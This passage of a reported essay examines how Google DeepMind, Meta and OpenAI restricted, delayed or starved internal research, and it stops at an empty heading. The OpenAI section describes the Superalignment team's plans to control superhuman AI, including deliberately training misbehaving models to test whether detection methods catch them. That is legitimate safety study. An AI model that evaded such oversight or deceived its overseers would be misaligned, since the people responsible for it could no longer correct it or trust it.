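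Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025) reports that, according to three former researchers, DeepMind was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini, Google's main AI model, look bad beside others. An embargo on a new design is a normal way to protect a competitive advantage, but withholding work because it makes Gemini look bad is closer to suppression. That work would include a test showing that Gemini is less safe than its competitors.

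According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Releasing it could have made Gemini look better, so managers may have had another motive, such as avoiding a public exchange of criticism with a competitor. For anyone worried about safety, the effect is similar, because users of both companies' models lose information about their flaws.

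Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, but did not say how many papers it had refused or delayed. All these accounts come from the same newspaper investigation, so they do not confirm one another. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the chief executive of Iris.ai, an AI start-up, warned that the restrictions would slow innovation, but this is an outsider's prediction.

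Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12, according to the data firm Zeki. A quarter of those who had left in the past year went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that tighter publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

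The rules may have contributed, but the figures cannot show how much. According to another Fortune (2026) article that month, Google's models had fallen behind the best American ones, and talented people might leave for that reason alone. Most of the companies Zeki lists as destinations also restrict publication, including OpenAI, whose disputes over unpublished findings began before 2026. A researcher who moves to one of them may want better pay or more computing power and not expect to publish freely.

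### The chatbot Google would not release

Google's executives have also vetoed their researchers' plans on safety grounds. In January 2020 the company described Meena, a chatbot built on a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, but said it was not yet offering a demonstration to outsiders because of unresolved problems with safety and bias. Daniel De Freitas had started the chatbot as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined him.

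In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the two men had pressed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to add it to Google Assistant and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The executives may also have had commercial reasons, since a chatbot could embarrass a search company by inventing answers, or reduce clicks on advertisements if it answered well.

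Google refused to release the chatbot but continued to pay for the research. It renamed the chatbot LaMDA and showed it at a developer conference in May 2021. By January 2022 LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, according to Bender's slides, more than 50 times as many as Meena. The original side project resembles bootlegging, but Google had long encouraged staff to spend some of their time on their own ideas, so De Freitas may not have needed permission. There is no sign that he or Shazeer gave the public access against orders. Their work inside the company was mostly approved development, combined with persistent lobbying.

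Even so, their work made Google's decision to wait harder to maintain. With each improvement, the case for a launch grew stronger and the researchers learned more about how to build a similar product elsewhere. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which was not bound by Google's safety standards and opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Continuing the work outside Google weakened a safety decision in this case, whereas Gebru and Bender's paper made a safety warning public despite Google's objections.

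De Freitas and Shazeer presumably believed that their managers were too cautious, just as Gebru believed that hers were too defensive, but that does not show that the chatbot was ready. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the company's chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The lawsuit does not prove her claim, and Google's executives may never have thought of this particular danger. Still, it is a reason to judge a veto by the risk at stake rather than assume that the researcher who defies or escapes it is right.

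Google remained cautious until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It then declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, according to Fortune's article on DeepMind. In March 2023 it publicly released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. It had a model available because it had continued development for years.

In 2020, Google blocked a paper about the dangers of language models because it found the paper too bleak, and blocked the release of its own language model because it considered the model too risky. Both decisions protected the company's reputation, which may explain the apparent contradiction, though different executives may have disagreed about the technology.

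In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both founders back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later introduced Shazeer in an interview as one of the three co-leads of Gemini.

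## Meta: research on harm to its users

Google's reviewers mostly blocked or changed papers that researchers had already written. Former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, say the company also blocked work at earlier stages. Executives turned down proposals that would have made people use the platforms less, and the company stopped an experiment on its users' well-being after a pilot. Two researchers who later testified to the Senate said lawyers also removed questions from surveys before anyone could answer them.

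Much of the evidence on the rejected proposals and the experiment comes from a court brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), written by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta. The brief quotes employees' own words from internal documents and depositions (sworn pretrial interviews), but the lawyers chose the quotations to win their case. Some of the documents stayed sealed until March 2026, when the districts filed partly unsealed versions, according to the docket of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

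### Proposals that would have reduced engagement

Meta's ranking algorithms determine which posts each person sees and in what order. They favour posts likely to produce engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares, because people who spend longer on the platforms see more advertisements. But posts can also hold people's attention by misleading them or turning them against one another.

In 2017 a senior research leader at Instagram wrote that, because Meta relied on AI, it could not control when somebody used content to manipulate people's opinions and moods. The researcher recommended warning the public about how the product affected them and giving people more control over it. Meta did not issue the warning, according to the districts' brief.

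Joshua Simons, a research scientist at Facebook AI from 2018 to 2022, testified that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and his executive team would put "the existing system of engagement" ahead of safety when they received proposals that would reduce engagement. Another senior researcher, who worked at Meta from 2017 to 2022, testified that the company rejected research-based recommendations because they would have limited metrics such as engagement.

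Both accounts were given under oath, but the quoted testimony does not identify the proposals. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Meta demanded stronger evidence for a change that would reduce polarisation than for one that would increase use. The testimony also does not show whether Meta stopped staff from studying polarisation or only refused to act on what they found. In the second case, Meta would have vetoed changes to the product, and the research itself may have continued with approval.

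Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, said at a September 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), that he had once tried to make a ranking algorithm safer by examining its coefficients, the numbers that set how much each signal counts. The engineers told him they did not look at the coefficients, because if engagement went up, the algorithm must be good.

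Sattizahn also worked on Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods. He wrote in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that product teams there refused to stop people from messaging strangers with a single click because they feared lowering engagement, which largely determined their bonuses. He later joined a team that built features for religious groups. The team rejected his suggestions for community standards and better staff training, and worked instead on features such as a prayer-hands response to posts. Colleagues feared losing their jobs if they did not quickly build something that increased engagement.

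Refusals to add staff are easier to document because the emails survive. In April 2017 Kevin Systrom, then head of Instagram, asked Zuckerberg for more safety staff. Zuckerberg replied that he supported the projects but probably couldn't provide 13 engineers soon, because Facebook had "more extreme issues". This looks like an ordinary choice between two safety problems. In April 2019 a senior executive told Zuckerberg that 3.1 per cent of people had severe "problematic use" of Facebook and asked for 24 more staff to work on well-being. Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, answered that he did not see Instagram funding this any time soon, so the team had to continue with its existing staff.

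These requests concerned safety and well-being in general, so they are only weak evidence about research on polarisation. None of this testimony describes a researcher who secretly kept working on a rejected change to the ranking. A scientist with access to the data could have kept analysing it, but would have needed approval to change what users saw. Meta did not ban the subject of polarisation, since it planned to measure polarisation, among other things, in an experiment in late 2019.

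### Project Mercury

Meta planned the experiment with the survey company Nielsen and gave it the code name Project Mercury. The researchers would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while a comparison group kept using them as usual. They would then use surveys, the platforms' logs and data from people's phones to compare the two groups' polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life.

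The random choice was important because people who quit Facebook on their own may already be unhappier or busier than those who stay, so comparing the two groups would not show how Facebook had affected them. Outside researchers had already studied the question, but Meta's staff thought their own design was much better.

By September 2020 the team had results from pilot tests. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. The districts' brief describes the pilot without giving the number of participants, the size of the effects or any result for polarisation.

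Meta then stopped the project, and staff recorded that it did so because "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, who led the company's global affairs, asked whether the company could attribute the whole effect to that. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third passed on a colleague's warning that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies. The messages are good evidence that people inside Meta doubted the official reason at the time, but do not show who made the decision.

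Meta has maintained that the study's method was flawed. A spokesman said the company ended the study for that reason and had worked diligently to make its products safer, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Legal Reader quotes a fuller explanation that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, posted on Twitter. He said Meta had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, used the pilot to test whether the design worked, and stopped because it did not.

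An expectation effect occurs when people feel better because they expect to. Drug trials control for this by giving some patients a dummy pill, so that nobody knows who received the real one. A break from Facebook has no dummy version, so someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for people may report feeling better after a week away, whether or not Facebook was harming them.

That is a serious objection to a study based on self-reports, but it does not show that expectation explained the entire result. Meta could have checked whether people who already thought well of Facebook improved too, or published the pilot with a warning about its limits. Stone's account would be more convincing if the team had a plan from before the pilot for how to recognise expectation effects and when to stop. Without one, it is hard to know whether Meta would have ended the project if people had reported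 feeling worse without Facebook.

The districts' lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 the company answered "No" when senators asked whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. The pilot measured what happened when people left Facebook for a week, and the quoted results do not separate out teenage girls, so it does not directly prove that this answer was false. The lawyers also cite a 2019 presentation in which young people blamed Instagram for their increased anxiety and depression. It concerns the right age group, but young people's views about the cause are not a measured correlation.

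Meta continued to study well-being after Mercury. In 2022 it surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85 per cent of those in the United States agreed that social media can be addictive. In 2023, after senior leaders resolved a legal dispute over the project, researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 37 per cent paid little attention to how they were using Instagram and 28 per cent had trouble controlling their use. One employee did not want the study to have a catchy acronym, because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. According to the brief, Meta has not disclosed the results.

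Approved research on the general subject therefore continued, but these surveys could not replace the experiment. They could identify teenagers who struggled to control their use, but could not show what would happen if those teenagers stopped. The brief does not report that anyone continued Mercury unofficially, and the study would have been hard to hide because it required Meta's user data and a contract with Nielsen.

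### After the 2021 leak

In 2021 Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen gave Congress and the press a large collection of internal research, including a 2019 survey in which one in five teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Meta responded by releasing copies of the research presentations with its own notes. The researchers complained privately that the notes made them look incompetent. The researcher who wrote the survey testified that one of the notes "makes it sound like I was just guessing".

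Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, another former researcher, say that Meta also tightened its control over new research after the leak. Both worked in Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality (VR) headsets. People wearing the headsets can meet and talk to strangers, who appear as moving figures in a three-dimensional world. Savage joined the division in January 2022 and for a time was the only researcher there studying whether its software was safe for children.

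The two testified to the Senate under oath in September 2025. They and four other current or former employees had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. This makes their account stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint, but parts of it are second-hand, such as Savage's description of what happened to colleagues on Instagram.

By their account, each researcher on a sensitive subject had an assigned lawyer who reviewed plans, data and reports. Savage (2025) says in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, that lawyers rejected topics, edited survey questions, removed information from reports and decided who could read them. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) adds that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing in VR, and made her feel that persisting would risk her job.

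In one of Sattizahn's first VR studies, 44 per cent of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. The harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. Sattizahn (2025) recounts in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that a Meta lawyer then told him to remove every survey question about emotions or psychological well-being. When he objected, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." Without those questions, later surveys could not show whether the distress was getting worse or whether a new safety feature had reduced it.

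### Meta's denial

Meta told The Washington Post that the researchers' examples were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Savage quotes Meta's more detailed replies to answer them.

| Researchers' claim | Basis | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers rejected studies and edited results | Testimony by Sattizahn and Savage | Lawyers advise but never edit results; research leaders choose the studies |
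| Meta had staff erase evidence of sexual demands on children in Germany | Testimony by Sattizahn | Privacy laws require deletion of data collected from under-13s without a parent's consent |
| Managers approved a study of how to detect users' ages, then cancelled it | Savage's written answers | Meta was already developing parental controls and a check on birth dates |
| A lawyer steered a researcher away from data on under-13s | An unnamed researcher's affidavit | The lawyer was helping him to meet the study's approved objective |

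The German dispute is partly about the law. The researchers were interviewing a mother when her older son described what had happened to his younger brother. Sattizahn and Savage argue that the privacy laws did not apply, because nobody interviewed the younger boy or recorded anything that identified him, and that the mother had consented anyway. A lawyer could reasonably worry that a recording of the boy's mother and brother might identify him. That would be a reason to delete the recording and keep an anonymous note of the danger, but Sattizahn says Meta wanted all the evidence erased.

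Meta's explanation for cancelling the age study, called Project Horton, is also incomplete. Savage had proposed it because the company relied on users to state their own ages, and children often lie. The study would have explored other methods, such as estimating a person's age from their height or the distance between their pupils. She says Meta had already released the parental controls when managers approved Horton, so the controls were not a new reason to drop it. Managers may still have expected the birth-date check to be enough, although it also relied on users' own answers, which Savage considered unreliable.

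Stone also said that Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022. The researchers did not claim that Meta had banned such research, which is what this figure would refute. Sattizahn says that the whistleblowers did many of the studies themselves. Savage points out that an approved study may never happen, as with Horton, and that research on adults does not reveal much about children. It would be more useful to know how many of the studies dealt with children, how many Meta completed and which questions its lawyers removed.

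### A veto before there is any data

Legal review can suppress research more thoroughly than a refusal to publish, because it can prevent the data from being collected. Suppose a researcher wants to ask 1,000 teenagers whether a stranger in VR has ever requested a sexual picture. If 200 say yes, that result can reach a product team, a journalist or, as happened with Mercury, a court. But if a lawyer removes the question beforehand, employees have no finding to leak, and a spokesperson can truthfully say that the company has no data on the problem.

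In 2023 Meta said it had no record of large numbers of under-age users in VR. Savage attributes this to the company deliberately avoiding the data. Sattizahn says that outside contractors stored reports of harm so that Meta could claim not to know about them.

Sattizahn's earlier survey had found distress, so the lawyer who removed his questions could guess what the answers would be. DuPont could also guess the result when it decided not to test a chemical that had already caused tumours in other people's experiments.

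Lawyers have legitimate reasons to review research with children. They need to make sure that parents consent and that the company does not keep private details it has no right to hold. They may also warn a researcher that a careless sentence could mislead a jury. One way to distinguish these concerns from suppression is to ask whether a better method would satisfy the lawyer. A researcher can ask a parent for consent if an 11-year-old cannot give it, but no change to the method will satisfy a lawyer who does not want the company to know the answer.

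Both researchers describe objections of that last kind. Sattizahn says that lawyers refused entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results, and Savage says that the legal department told her the new rules were meant to "mitigate risk" to the company. Meta says that the rules were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions. In an internal document that Savage quotes from The Washington Post, staff were told to balance openness against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". This supports the researchers' account more than the company's, because a concern for accuracy would not explain why conducting the research was itself a risk.

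Senator Richard Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee that documents he had received described a "social issues protocol", which restricted research on suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking by labelling these topics sensitive. If his account is accurate, the restrictions were company policy, not just a few lawyers being cautious.

Savage's lawyer could also block research by taking a long time. Meta planned to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, and Savage needed to study children aged 10 to 12. Managers wanted the project to move quickly, but her lawyer took several months to find a way she might be allowed to do the research, and she never got permission. Meta says it consulted children and their parents as it created accounts for this age group. Both accounts may be true if someone else did the consulting.

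### App reviews and a secret document

Savage still did some work on the question Meta had told her not to study. She read public reviews of VR apps and collected parents' and other users' accounts of children being harmed. This was close to continuing the research unofficially, although she does not say whether her manager approved. She needed no participants, budget or private data, so lawyers had few opportunities to stop her.

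The reviews were a poor substitute for a survey because reviewers are not a representative sample. They could show that some children met sexual predators or bullies in VR, but Savage could not work out how often. She told the Senate she wished she could give a percentage. Meta said it did not consider app reviews a reliable guide to users' ages. Savage replied that she had used them to learn about harm.

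Some research also circulated secretly. When Savage was investigating possible dangers to children, a Facebook researcher gave her a long document on the bullying children experience there and asked her not to share it or tell anyone where she got it. This let her use existing research that she might otherwise have had to repeat.

Sattizahn objected openly. He says lawyers warned researchers that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves. Senator Charles Grassley told the hearing that Meta rated Sattizahn as exceeding expectations in a March 2023 performance review, and that Sattizahn raised concerns in October that the company was breaking a children's privacy law. Meta fired him six months later. The timing is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it.

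Savage had left Meta in 2023 and was working for eBay when she testified. She and Sattizahn made earlier findings public, which is different from continuing the research. Both want an independent body to study Meta's products but warn that it would need the company's internal data. Users do not always remember correctly what they did, so a survey by outsiders cannot show, for example, how many parents have switched on a safety feature.

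### What the courts decided in 2026

After a hearing in January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a Kentucky school district could proceed with its negligence and public nuisance claims against Meta and three other companies. The companies had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts. On 29 June the same court refused Meta's request for summary judgment against 29 states, which accuse the company of misleading the public about harm to young users. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a jury could reasonably find that Meta made untrue statements when it denied that its platforms were addictive.

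Meta had argued that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis and that the science was at best uncertain. In response, the judge cited the company's own research, including a 2019 presentation that described addiction as common on Instagram. The states could use Meta's findings against it even though it had not published them, which helps explain why a company's lawyers might prefer that researchers not ask certain questions.

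The judge also considered the federal law that requires websites to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. She found it undisputed that Meta had not met those requirements, but left for trial the question of whether Meta had to meet them.

Lanier (2026), who helped to try *KGM v. Meta and Google*, describes it in *Written Testimony* as the first social media addiction case that an American jury had decided. She submitted her statement to a Senate hearing in May, whose organisers presented the recent verdicts as a reason for new federal laws.

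None of the rulings settles why Meta ended Project Mercury. A judge considering a request for summary judgment must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the request, so the court decided only that the school district and the states had enough evidence for a trial. The states' case is about Facebook and Instagram, so it is unlikely to test what Sattizahn and Savage said about virtual reality.

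## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: refused computing power and unpublished findings

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. People who knew the team's work say executives kept refusing its requests for chips, though nobody has reported an order to stop the research. Two other researchers, Miles Brundage in 2024 and Tom Cunningham in 2025, left OpenAI after becoming frustrated with the limits on what they could publish.

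### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In 2023 developers relied heavily on having people judge a model's answers, then training the model to give more of the kind those people preferred. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, warned that this would fail once AI systems were much smarter than the people judging them. Their four-year plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to expand its efforts.

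To check that the automated researcher was safe, the team planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in a model's internal workings. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its methods caught them. All of this meant training and running models many times, so the plan needed a lot of computing power.

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which meant a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. The wording was easy to misread. The South China Morning Post described a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it did not yet have. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’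 AI* (2023).

The timing was even less clear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody ever explained to the team whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips, the team would have had 2,000 throughout under the first schedule, 500 throughout under the second, and 100 to 200 until the summer of 2026 under the third.

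OpenAI was also inconsistent about who would use the computing power.

| Statement | Who or what the computing power was for |
|---|---|
| Opening of the July 2023 announcement | "This effort", immediately after introducing the new team |
| Later in the same announcement | The problem of superintelligence alignment, with many teams expected to contribute |
| Post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2024 | Safety efforts "across the entire company" |

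The first two descriptions are compatible, since OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem. Altman's is broader, because work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT would also count towards the 20 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI had described that work as separate from the new team's.

### The refused requests

OpenAI allocated its computing power every quarter. Between allocations, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it received far less than a fifth of the computing power in the regular budget and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for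 comment.

The New Yorker attributed its 2026 figure of 1 to 2 per cent to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. Thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage from the article in which a researcher adds that most of this computing power was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers believed that the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

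Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so the second report is not necessarily independent confirmation. The two percentages also differ slightly in what they measure, because the promise concerned the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's total, which may have grown. For 2 per cent of the total to equal the full fifth, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold during the team's short life. If OpenAI meant to provide 5 per cent a year, growth of two and a half times would have been enough. The team clearly got much less than it expected, but whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then depends partly on a schedule that it never announced.

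Sutskever's position may also have mattered. In November 2023, he and other board members voted to fire Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after this. Sources also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if Sutskever had reduced the shortage but never ended it.

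OpenAI appears to have refused the requests because it considered other uses of its chips more valuable, not to suppress the research. None of these accounts suggests that executives feared what the team would find. But OpenAI had already benefited from its promise of computing power, which Leike told the New Yorker was "a pretty effective retention tool". That makes the refusals different from turning down an ordinary proposal. It would help to know how often OpenAI approved other research teams' flex requests, because a general shortage would be a better excuse than a shortage that mainly affected one team.

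The evidence suggests that OpenAI's executives made their Superalignment promise without working out how to keep it, then gave it low priority when teams competed for chips. In the post, thezvi goes too far in concluding that Superalignment "was always fake", since OpenAI gave the problem to its chief scientist and assigned about 25 people to it.

### What a team can do without enough chips

A shortage of chips can stop a large experiment by making it too slow. Suppose an experiment needs 1,000 chips for 30 days. A team with 50 chips would need 600 days for the same computation, and a large model might not fit on so few. By the time the experiment finished, the company would probably have replaced the model being studied.

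Researchers also usually need more than one run. To learn whether a safety method will still work on more capable systems, they test it on models of several sizes and look for a trend. They repeat runs to check that a result was not luck, and change one part of the method at a time to see which part made the difference. A team with enough computing power for only one large run may be unable to interpret the result.

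The Superalignment team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people, and the stronger one for a future AI system that people could not fully understand. But a source told Kahn that the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

A team refused computing power can still work on theory, train small models, query existing ones and reanalyse published results. Such work can be valuable, but methods that succeed on a small model may fail on a large one. This was a particular problem for Superalignment, whose purpose was to find out what would happen when current methods stopped working.

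There is no report that anyone on the team secretly ran the refused experiments. Chuck House could get extra hours from Hewlett-Packard's workshops in exchange for a keg of beer, but people waiting for chips would almost certainly notice if a researcher used hundreds of them for a month.

### The team's end and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then told the remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research.

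Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. According to Kahn, they described an approach that emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical ways to make later ones safe. This is a reasonable research strategy, because testing a real model can reveal problems nobody predicted. The refusals could then have been an ordinary choice between projects. But they gave this explanation only after the team had ended, and it fits poorly with the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI said that current methods would not scale to superintelligence and that breakthroughs were necessary.

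Five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, then asked in a letter published by Schatz's office whether OpenAI would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to give 20 per cent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman gave his company-wide version of the commitment the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced.

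These replies did not address the complaint that one team had been refused computing power. A company could use a fifth of its 2023 computing power to check its latest chatbot and still do little research on superintelligence. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue in 2024 that it had plenty of time left. Outsiders could judge that argument only if OpenAI published what it counted as safety research and how much computing power it had used so far.

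Former employees also had a financial reason to say little. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to take back vested equity, meaning shares already earned, from former employees who criticised it publicly. Altman said he had not known about this provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI would no longer enforce such agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. At Philip Morris, confidentiality agreements had stopped DeNoble and Mele from publishing their research. OpenAI researchers who signed an exit agreement could still study the same question elsewhere, but risked losing a great deal of money if they explained why they had left.

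### What Leike could take to Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to continue working on the same problem. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had founded Anthropic, a direct competitor, after leaving in 2020. Among the researchers whose work Google, Meta and OpenAI refused, Leike had one of the easiest routes to continuing, because another company with large models and many chips wanted him to.

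He could take his expertise and anything OpenAI had published, including the December 2023 experiments. OpenAI had said when it announced the project that it would share the results broadly and wanted to contribute to the safety of other companies' models. But he had to leave behind OpenAI's chips, unreleased models and unpublished results. He also lost his influence over the next OpenAI model, so any method he developed at Anthropic would protect OpenAI's users only if OpenAI adopted it. Anthropic's managers could refuse him chips too, since they faced a similar choice between research and products.

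Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over his loss of trust in the company's leaders, told Fortune (2024) in August that, by his estimate, about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system as capable as a person. He did not think the others had left as a group and described people "individually giving up". Those who stayed may have continued their research with approval under other managers, though with fewer people to do it.

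### Brundage and the cost of publication review

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years. As its senior adviser on AGI readiness, he judged how well prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. He left in October 2024 and gave several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted more time for questions about the whole industry, more independence from a company he was supposed to assess, and more freedom to publish. He also thought he had already told executives and the board much of what he had to say about the gaps in OpenAI's own readiness.

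He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and considered some limits reasonable for a company, but the limits had "become too much" for him.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* later presented the publishing limits as the reason Brundage left. He said it was hard to decide which of his reasons was most important. He did not name a paper that OpenAI had blocked, and he still hoped to publish one with the company about levels of AI capability. His account therefore shows that review had become a burden, but not that managers had vetoed a particular finding. Even without a veto, that burden can affect what researchers study, because someone with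 many ideas will drop some of them if every paper on a sensitive subject requires months of discussion with several departments.

Brundage planned to start or join an AI policy nonprofit. He expected to know less about the most advanced systems, though he thought companies' internal systems were not far ahead of what the public could use. In exchange, people would have less reason to dismiss his warnings as company hype. He thought working outside a company was more often the better choice for policy research than for safety and security work, perhaps because policy research depends less on access to unreleased models.

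Leaving also made it easier for him to criticise OpenAI. In March 2025 he accused it of "rewriting history" about its approach to releasing its GPT-2 language model in 2019, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. This was an independent assessment by someone who had worked there at the time, though it did not continue any refused research.

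OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left, another Fortune (2024) article reported. Its economists moved under Aaron Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the rest went to various teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building.

### The economists' complaint

Economists studying AI might estimate how many jobs it will replace, while safety researchers might test whether a model deceives its users. The two fields overlap when the economic effects are themselves a serious harm. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed economic disruption among the risks it was working on, along with misuse and disinformation. Both kinds of research can also produce findings that make the company's product look bad.

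In December 2025 WIRED, whose sources included anonymous insiders, reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and preferred to release favourable results. Cunningham had left the economic research team that September, and at least one colleague had also left. According to eWeek, he wrote in an internal farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

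Kwon answered the concerns in an internal Slack message that WIRED saw. He wrote that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was also "an actor in the world" because it built and released the technology its economists studied, and that people therefore expected it to take responsibility for the results.

Kwon may have meant that a company which discovers that its product will cost people their jobs should do something about it, not just publish a paper. That is a sensible demand to make of executives. Or he may have meant that researchers should hold back bad news until the company has a response. That would resemble the rule against publishing problems without solutions that Saunders attributes to Chris Lehane, the executive Chatterji reported to. The economists could measure job losses but had no power to fix them, so such a rule could delay their findings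 indefinitely.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covered possible disruption as well as benefits. The expansion is good evidence that OpenAI valued the subject, but it does not disprove the accusation of selective publication, because a larger team can produce more favourable papers while its managers hold back unfavourable ones.

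The team had recently reported that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. To apply the double standard test, an outsider would need to find a result about lost jobs based on equally good data, and to know what managers did with it. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies such a paper in its account of WIRED's report. Cunningham's message is evidence that an experienced member of the team thought advocacy was interfering with research, but the evidence of suppression is much weaker than at Philip Morris, where the rejected papers are known by name.

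Publishing bad news does not necessarily make a company more independent. According to eWeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of office work. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would benefit it. Whether or not Sacks was right, a frightening forecast can serve a company's interests too, so outsiders should ask to see the data behind it.

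### Cunningham's research at METR

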